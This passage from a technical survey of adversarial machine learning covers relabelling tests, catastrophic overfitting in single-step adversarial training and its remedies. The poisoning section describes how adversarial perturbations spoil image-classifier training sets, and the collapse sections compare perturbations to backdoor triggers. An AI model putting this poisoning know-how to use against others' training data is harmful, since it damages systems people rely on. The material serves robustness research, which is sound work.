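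They also added the perturbations to uniform noise instead of photographs, which removes any visible content that could help or mislead the new network. The new networks reached 28% to 33% on MNIST and 26% to 30% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but stayed at about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance. The starting image would make no difference for a linear victim, but it evidently mattered a lot for the CIFAR-10 networks.

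### The distillation objection

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so that the new model acquires some of what the existing one learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the relabelling test is an indirect form of distillation and that the perturbations are not necessary.

To show this, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. He then trained a new ResNet-18 on these unaltered images with the first model's wrong labels, and it classified 49.7% of the ordinary test set correctly.

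He also used a network that was 99.1% accurate on MNIST digits to label the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of MNIST test digits correctly, although it had not been trained on any digits. When he rescaled the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of MNIST, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

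Wallace also ran a small version of the relabelling test on 32 random points in a plane with random labels. One network learned all 32 labels, and a new network trained on adversarial examples made against the first recovered 23 of the original labels. As in the experiment with pure noise, the points contained no classes to discover.

Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this and say that it supports their view. Their experiments worked across architectures, so the new network could have copied the victim's features, as they hypothesise, but not its weights. They explain Wallace's first experiment in the same way. A half-trained network might label a horse on a green background as a frog, and a new network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

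They also argue against the idea that any large set of points labelled consistently with the victim would be enough to recover it. This holds for a linear classifier, which can be determined from about as many points as it has input dimensions, but deep networks are far more flexible. They cite other researchers who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. Nakkiran's perturbed images are a better counterexample, since his victim's predictions match nearly all of their labels and a new network trained on them still learns nothing useful.

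In Wallace's experiments the labels came from the victim network, so they carry information about what it learned. A new network can therefore learn from wrong labels without perturbations, as Wallace says. In the relabelling test with random targets, the labels carry no such information, so the new network can learn from the victim only through the perturbations. When Kumano and colleagues left the perturbations out of their two-class experiments, accuracy stayed around 50%.

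Distillation is therefore a fair description of the test but not much of an objection to its result. It describes the 96% learner in the worked example and the 50% learner equally well, since both learned what the victim's perturbations contained. They differ only in accuracy on new clean data. The objection does rule out treating perturbations as direct evidence of what is in the data, because they reveal only what one victim has extracted from it.

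### Perturbations as poison

If a new model learns from perturbations, someone could use them to spoil a training set. Nakkiran pointed out this risk in 2019 without testing it. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial examples with their original labels are useless for training a classifier for natural images. These examples did more damage than then-recent methods designed for poisoning. The same kind of images were useful for training when labelled with the adversarial class. Fowl and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples contain useful content with the wrong labels, and they released a poisoned version of ImageNet for others to study the effect.

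In the two-class example, poisoning and relabelling use the same inputs. If an attacker moves every input away from its true class with FGSM at ε = 0.06, a learner trained on the wrong labels reaches 69% accuracy, and one trained on the true labels reaches 31%. If the attacker builds the perturbations only from the victim's estimation errors, the learner trained on the true labels still reaches 89%. In this setting, a perturbation that carries no signal about the classes is not an effective poison.

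That last point does not hold in general, because backdoors that put a different meaningless mark on each class's images could also make a network fail on clean images. So failure after training with the original labels shows only that new networks respond to the perturbations. Success after training with adversarial labels is better evidence for the feature account, because a meaningless pattern would not help a network classify natural images.

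*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports that adversarial training can remove the effect of such poisons, and describes an attempt to build poisons that survive it. One would expect small patterns to have this weakness, because the attacks during training keep overwriting them.

### One step compared with many

On a linear model, FGSM and PGD end at the same point, so their perturbations carry the same signal. On deep networks, the comparison is open. Ilyas et al., Mouton et al., Crawford et al. and Kumano et al. all used 100-step PGD for their relabelling tests on deep networks, and Nakkiran used ten steps. None of them ran the test with FGSM, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

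The closest experiments are in Kumano and colleagues' second paper, which used a single gradient step on networks with one hidden layer. They tested artificial data and two pairs of image classes, the digits 1 and 2 from MNIST and T-shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. Their main artificial dataset has 100 coordinates with class averages of ±0.3, which makes the classes exactly as separable as in the worked example. But with 1,000 training examples, each class average is more than nine times the error in estimating it. A victim that simply averaged its data would get essentially every sign right, so the perturbations could hardly have contained much besides signal. The researchers also plotted the best result from several learning rates, which inflates any result close to chance.

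Their step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed L2 length, whereas FGSM keeps only the signs. This makes little difference in the worked example, where a gradient step of the same L2 length would give the new learner 97% accuracy instead of 96%. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 10,000 coordinates carry signal, with class averages of ±0.3 in those and zero elsewhere. The victim is as accurate as before, and a learner trained on gradient steps still reaches 97%. But FGSM changes the 9,900 uninformative coordinates as much as the informative ones, so a learner trained on its steps reaches only about 60%. The FGSM step still cuts the victim's accuracy to about 4%, while a second victim keeps 95%.

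Taking signs could therefore obscure the signal without making the attack look weaker. This does not seem to happen in deep networks, at least over many steps. PGD under an L-infinity limit also uses gradient signs, and new networks learned from its perturbations in Kumano and colleagues' tests and in tests on medical images. No one has tested whether the gradient at the original image alone contains enough signal.

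There are reasons to expect a single gradient-sign step to carry some features that generalise. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* found that FGSM perturbations transfer somewhat better than those from multi-step attacks, which suggests that extra steps partly fit the perturbation to the model being attacked. FGSM also moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, so whatever pattern it adds is as strong as the limit allows. However, FGSM can't correct its direction along the way, as PGD can. I would guess that the result is weak but positive with random targets, and I am less confident about fixed ones.

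A targeted FGSM step often fails to produce the target class, so the test should keep every image, whether or not the attack worked. Keeping only the successes would select images that the victim network already scored as similar to the target, such as horses on green backgrounds with the label "frog". The labels would then contain some of what the victim had learned, as in Wallace's experiments, and a new network could learn from them without using the perturbations.

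## Training on gradient-sign perturbations: label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

Researchers have trained networks on FGSM images since 2014, though for a different purpose from the relabelling test. In adversarial training, the images keep their true labels and the perturbations depend on the network's own weights, so the network can learn to produce perturbations that reveal those labels. This is the clearest known case of FGSM adding a pattern that a model uses but that does not help it classify clean images.

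### Reading the label from the perturbation

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, replacing half of the images in each batch with one-step adversarial versions. They drew a new ε for each image because networks trained with a single ε resisted only perturbations of that size. The table gives accuracy on 50,000 held-out images, with ε on the 0–255 pixel scale.

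| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, built with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM raised the network's accuracy by 10 to 12 points, although an attack is meant to lower it. At ε = 8, the network misclassified 23.4% of the clean images but only 11.3% of the perturbed ones, so the perturbation corrected the network's answer on at least 12% of the images.

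The FGSM formula contains the true label y, so the pattern of signs depends on y. Because a single step is also a simple and predictable change, a network can learn how the change differs between classes and infer y from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed with the true label but misclassifies the same image perturbed without it. The effect vanished with attacks that do not need the true label. It also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because these produce more varied perturbations.

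Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST because it was rare there. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the FGSM-trained network from 2014, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

For testing, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends replacing the true label in the FGSM formula with the network's most likely prediction. This works poorly in training. A network trained that way classified 40.9% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8, compared with 37.9% for a network without adversarial training. Training with steps towards a random class or the least likely class gave about 76%.

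Even these networks show the effect slightly. The one trained on random targets had 73.0% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 2 and 76.5% at ε = 8, so the larger perturbation reduced accuracy less. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking in networks trained on images built without true labels. It suggests that, for some perturbation sizes, moving an image along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it. If so, the effect can occur without the network recognising labels as such, as long as the loss starts to fall again before the step ends.

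One-step training gave no real protection against multi-step attacks. Under the basic iterative method at ε = 8, the network trained on steps towards the least likely class was 23.5% accurate, slightly below the 26.4% of an ordinary network.

### How a single step can miss

The two animal shelters example shows how a network can resist FGSM but no other attack. Dog photographs there have a speckle reading of +2 and cat photographs −2, and FGSM with ε at eight levels moves a dog photograph's reading to −6. No unaltered photograph has a reading of −6, so a network trained on FGSM images can learn that −6 means "dog". Suppose its score for "dog" is sin(πz/5.5), where z is the reading, and it answers "dog" when the score is positive.

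| Photograph of a dog | Reading | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | +2 | 0.91 | Dog |
| After an FGSM step of four levels | −2 | −0.91 | Cat |
| After an FGSM step of eight levels | −6 | 0.28 | Dog |
| After an eight-level step built with the label "cat" | +10 | −0.54 | Cat |

At +2 the score falls as the reading falls, so FGSM steps down eight levels to −6. If the score kept its slope from +2, it would be −0.99 at −6 and the attack would succeed, but the score starts rising again before then. PGD with two-level steps ends up alternating between −2 and −4, where the network answers "cat". This network classifies every clean image and every eight-level FGSM image correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero.

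The last row shows label leaking, where the network predicts whichever label was used to compute the FGSM perturbation. For example, a perturbation computed with the label "cat" should push the image away from that label, but the network classifies the perturbed image as "cat".

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training had a poor reputation by 2020. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that it can nearly match PGD training with much less computation. They also identified a failure they named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains robustness for a while, then loses all of it within a few passes through the data. Its accuracy under PGD falls to 0% while its accuracy under FGSM rises.

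The name is slightly misleading, because ordinary overfitting means doing well on training images and badly on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the attack, and its robust accuracy falls to zero on the training images too.

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD, restarted from ten random points.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
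|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

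The collapse is so sudden that a five-step PGD attack on a single batch can detect it during training. When Wong and colleagues stopped the first version in the table just before its collapse, its accuracy was 38.86% under PGD but only 71.14% on clean images because it had not finished training.

They suggested that the collapse comes from training at the corners of the permitted range. An L-infinity limit confines each image to a box, and FGSM from the original image usually ends at a corner of that box. The network is never trained on smaller changes and may become robust only at the corners. In support, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie between the original values and the limit, while those against a robust network tended to lie near the limit.

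Later experiments refuted this conjecture. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion trained a network with PGD perturbations forced to the corners, and it did not collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that random starts help by making the perturbations smaller on average. A later method prevented the collapse with larger perturbations, so size cannot be the whole explanation either.

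Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, plotted the decision boundaries of collapsed networks. FGSM training had created a new boundary along the direction of the perturbation, and small FGSM steps fooled the network more effectively than full ones. They also trained networks with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. These networks also collapsed, but apparently defeated the attack in a different way. No new boundary appeared along the perturbation, but the perturbations shrank until they no longer worked.

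### What a collapsed network responds to

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) found label information in FGSM perturbations after a collapse, which some researchers had described as meaningless. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until it collapsed, then gave each image a random label and used that label to build an FGSM perturbation. A normal network should predict that label less than 10% of the time, because the perturbation pushes the image away from it. After training at ε = 16/255, the collapsed network predicted it more than 90% of the time. At 8/255 the rate reached about 40%.

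This is an extreme form of label leaking. The random labels could not have come from the picture, so the network must have taken them from the perturbations. He et al. call this content "self-information" because the network's own weights produce it.

They also located much of the mechanism. In a network that had collapsed at 8/255, they removed the one channel out of 64 in the first layer whose output varied most across images. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points from 75.9%. In a network that had not collapsed, the same removal lowered accuracy under FGSM by 2.6 points. When they resumed training after the removal, the collapsed network regained some robustness and kept it for several passes through the data. The effect was less specific to FGSM accuracy in a wider network with only 16 channels in that layer, where removing one also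 lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this behaviour to a backdoor. They argue that the perturbations of a collapsed network contain a faint pattern for each class, which acts as a trigger. When they penalised similarity between each perturbation and the average perturbation for its class, FGSM training with random starts no longer collapsed at ε = 16/255. Accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21.0% at the end of training, compared with 0% without the penalty.

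This is only indirect evidence of triggers, because penalties that have nothing to do with classes can also prevent collapse. Zhao and colleagues' own measurements also complicate the claim, since perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions before the collapse but almost completely overlapping ones afterwards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the perturbation no longer distinguishes the classes and that the trigger is a small part of it. The random-label test by He and colleagues is stronger evidence because it shows directly that a network can recover the label.

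The network trained on the pattern can therefore use it, but the pattern fails to generalise in two of the four senses: it cannot help with clean images, which do not contain it, and it gives no protection against other attacks. These experiments do not show whether a second network could use it, and none of the studies seems to have run the relabelling test on perturbations from a collapsed network.

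The result also does not apply directly to FGSM on an ordinary network. Label leaking develops because the network trains on perturbations computed from its own gradients and the true label, so it can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. An ordinary network is not trained on perturbations, so it has had no opportunity to learn this.

### Adding a pattern to the images

He and colleagues describe what a network does after it collapses. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues asked whether the training images can cause the collapse in the first place. They suspected that easy, non-robust features tempt the network away from robust ones that are harder to learn. Since nobody can list the non-robust features of real photographs, they added features of their own:

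x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Here x is a CIFAR-10 image, y is its label, v(y) is a pattern for that class and β is the pattern's strength. Each pattern has broad light and dark areas, and its values are all +1 or −1, so the addition changes each pixel value by exactly β. They trained an 18-layer ResNet with FGSM for various values of β and ε and measured its robust accuracy with 50-step PGD.

At ε = 2/255 the network never collapsed. At 8/255 it collapsed for most values of β, as it does on the original images. The informative cases were 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images is stable:

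- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern and was about as robust as usual.
- When β was much larger than ε, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification, and robust accuracy was high.
- When β was close to ε, the network collapsed and its robust accuracy fell to zero.

They reproduced the collapse with a wider network, with L2 attacks, and on four other datasets, including one of house numbers and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

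A two-class example shows why the middle case is difficult. Suppose the pattern adds +βu to images of one class and −βu to images of the other, where u has length 1, and the original images have components along u between −γ and +γ. The smallest margin in favour of the correct class is then β − γ. A classifier that uses only the pattern is always right on clean images if β > γ, but it is robust only to L2 perturbations shorter than β − γ. With γ = 0.3 and β = 0.5, it makes no mistakes on clean images but fails once the perturbation limit exceeds 0.2. To resist larger attacks, the network also has to use the original image content.

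### The shuffled-pattern test

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which features the networks used, with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. They prepared one version of the test images with the correct patterns, one without patterns, and one in which each class had another class's pattern.

An ordinarily trained network had almost perfect accuracy on images with the correct patterns, chance accuracy on images without them, and close to zero on images with the wrong ones, because it had learned only the patterns. A PGD-trained network also did best with the correct patterns but stayed above chance on the other two sets, so it used both the patterns and the pictures.

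The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until about the eighth pass through the data. Then it collapsed, and its accuracy without patterns or with the wrong ones dropped sharply. It had gone back to relying on the patterns alone, as an ordinarily trained network does.

They confirmed this change inside the networks. Periodically during training, they trained a simple classifier on the output of the second-to-last layer to recognise the original CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy kept rising under PGD training. Under FGSM training, it rose at about the same rate, then declined after the collapse.

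### Curvature and the control experiment

FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear over a distance of ε. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from linearity by averaging the loss's maximum curvature around each of 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, because a multi-step attack finds damaging points that a single step misses when the loss is curved. Under FGSM it kept rising and ended about 100 times higher.

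Their explanation is that the network must combine the pattern with features of the picture to become robust, and that doing so makes it less linear. Eventually the loss curves so much that FGSM stops finding damaging perturbations. Training then no longer rewards robustness, and the network can drop the harder features.

A control experiment supports this account. Each image's component along the patterns was removed before the patterns were added. This sets γ to zero in the two-class formula, so the image can no longer interfere with the reading of the pattern. None of the tested combinations of β and ε caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low under both kinds of training. The network used only the images when β was below ε and only the patterns when β was above it.

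The first of those cases shows that an easy but fragile feature is not enough to cause a collapse. Training remained stable even though the pattern still predicted every label on clean images and an attack of size ε could still erase it. The network seems to collapse only when the easy feature and the harder ones interact. However, the control also changes how much robustness the pattern can provide, so it cannot separate the effect of combining features from that of an almost sufficient shortcut.

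### Two claims about non-robust features

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations from a collapsed network did not contain the non-robust features that the network used. Before the collapse, the perturbations visibly resembled the added patterns. Afterwards they looked like fine noise and no longer lined up with the patterns, although the network now relied on the patterns almost entirely.

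A gradient-based attack can fail to point along a feature the network depends on when the loss curves sharply around the image. The gradient describes the loss only very close to the image, so its direction can have little to do with the features that determine the network's prediction over a larger distance.

In the relabelling test, therefore, if a new network learned nothing from the original network's FGSM perturbations, the original might still have learned useful features that the gradient missed. Failure would be stronger evidence against such features if the original network's loss were known to be fairly smooth over the distance of the step.

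Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the later perturbations meaningless, while He and colleagues found label information in theirs. The two findings are compatible if "meaningless" means lacking features of the data. A perturbation can resemble no pattern in the images and still allow the network that produced it to identify the label used in the formula.

### From added patterns to photographs

The added patterns are unusually convenient features, since each one matches its label perfectly and the researchers chose patterns that overlap strongly with natural images. Photographs may contain no features this convenient, so the experiment shows that features of the data can cause a collapse, but not that they normally do.

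The best evidence from real photographs comes from an experiment in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered the high frequencies (the finest detail) out of CIFAR-10 and repeated the training without adding any patterns.

| Training | Original: clean | Original: robust | Filtered: clean | Filtered: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 85.6% | 0.0% | 81.1% | 47.0% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 80.9% | 50.6% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
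| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.0% | 29.2% | 66.9% | 28.4% |

At 8/255, the filter prevented the collapse and brought FGSM training close to PGD training. Changing only the images was enough to prevent it, as expected under their account. At 16/255, the filter made no difference to robust accuracy. They suggest that features robust enough for the smaller limit may not be robust enough for the larger one. Fine detail cannot be the only cause of collapse, since their own patterns were broad, and randomly chosen patterns caused collapse too.

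The artificial collapse resembles the natural one in two other ways. Curvature also rises sharply when FGSM training collapses on unmodified CIFAR-10, and methods that prevent the natural collapse can prevent the artificial one. Neither similarity is specific to the feature explanation, because any cause of high curvature would probably have the same effects and respond to the same methods.

They also prove that the problem they describe can occur. In their construction, one coordinate separates two classes perfectly, but the gap between them is too small to withstand an attack. The other coordinates contain a robust feature that no linear classifier can detect, namely whether a hidden set of bits has an odd or even number of ones. A robust classifier has to combine the two, so it must be non-linear. The proof does not establish whether photographs have this property.

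On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, networks that collapsed because of added patterns seemed robust even under PGD, and their vulnerability showed only under AutoAttack. After an ordinary collapse, by contrast, ten PGD steps are usually enough to fool the network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues interpret the collapse caused by added patterns as a stronger version of the same failure.

Their conclusion that features are "likely the primary catalyst" of collapse goes somewhat further than this evidence supports. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training on the same photographs collapsed or not depending on the attack's starting point and step size. The data may make a network prone to collapse, but whether it collapses also depends on how well the attack accounts for curvature in the loss.

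### How the remedies work

With a random start, the attack first moves the image to a random point within the limit, then computes the gradient there, takes the step and clips any value that exceeds the limit. When ε and the step are both eight levels, clipping reduces the average movement in the attack's direction to six levels. In the speckle example, this would take a dog from +2 to −4, where the network answers wrongly, and training would correct the error. If the step is 16 levels, every value ends at the full eight wherever it started, so the attack again reaches only the corners of the allowed region. This is consistent with the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw at a step of 16/255.

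Random starts may only postpone the problem, because a network could learn to bend its loss at six levels instead of eight. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed above ε = 6/255, and training with random starts collapsed above 9/255. He et al. tried a much stronger starting point at ε = 16/255 by running seven steps of PGD before the FGSM step, but the network still collapsed eventually. They found that multi-step PGD training at the same ε also collapsed when the step size was 12/255 or more, however many steps they used.

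Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed the clipping from FGSM with random starts, so that training perturbations could exceed the limit ε. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training stayed stable up to 11/255. N-FGSM (2022) also omits clipping and draws its starting noise from a range wider than ε. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), N-FGSM adjusts the step size to match. It needs no extra gradient computations.

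The speckle example cannot explain why N-FGSM works. In that example, random noise on 3,072 values would almost cancel out in the reading, so the step would still take the dog to −6. In real networks, the loss can curve in thousands of directions, and strong noise changes the point where the attack computes the gradient. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that stronger noise led to lower curvature on the images with added patterns.

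GradAlign acts on the curvature more directly. It compares the gradient at the original image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy, and adds a penalty when the two point in different directions. In a collapsed network, these gradients are nearly at right angles. The penalty keeps the loss close to linear, so a single step remains an effective attack. It also makes training considerably slower. When He and colleagues instead aligned the gradient at the original image with the gradient at its FGSM version, the network still collapsed. They suggest that the network could use the label information in the FGSM image to satisfy the penalty.

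### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing remedies. *SORA* (2026) sorts existing methods mainly by whether they add randomness, penalise the network for unwanted behaviour or adapt the step size. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) says that many fast methods can still collapse, and *FastAT Benchmark* calls the problem a central obstacle.

The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that, before a network collapses, a few FGSM images lower the loss instead of raising it. In its experiments, penalising changes in these abnormal images prevented the collapse with little extra computation. The finding resembles the 2017 explanation of label leaking, in which a step along the gradient could lower the loss. It suggests that collapse begins with a slight version of the same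 distortion.

Zhao and colleagues found that some weights in collapsed networks were far from the average for their layer, and that penalising these outliers kept training stable. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one pass could also restore stability, but the collapse tended to return. The table shows their results at the end of training for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255. FGSM-MEP, one of the methods they tested, starts each attack from a running average of perturbations from earlier passes and penalises differences between the network's outputs before and after the step.

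| Training method | Clean | FGSM | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The same with the weight penalty | 74.84% | 46.81% | 22.70% | 15.70% |
| GradAlign | 70.86% | 69.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP | 82.37% | 71.19% | 3.12% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP with the weight penalty | 65.33% | 46.19% | 32.73% | 22.21% |

GradAlign prevents collapse at smaller perturbation limits but collapsed in this comparison, so a remedy that works at 8/255 may need stronger settings at 16/255 or may fail there. The weight penalty lowered clean accuracy for both methods it stabilised. The networks that stayed stable had much lower accuracy under FGSM than those that collapsed, so high accuracy under FGSM after FGSM training is a warning sign rather than evidence of robustness.

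With both safeguards, single-step training can be competitive with PGD training. The last network in the table had 32.73% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 29.2% for Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' PGD-trained network at the same ε, though the two studies used different training schedules and slightly different versions of the attack.
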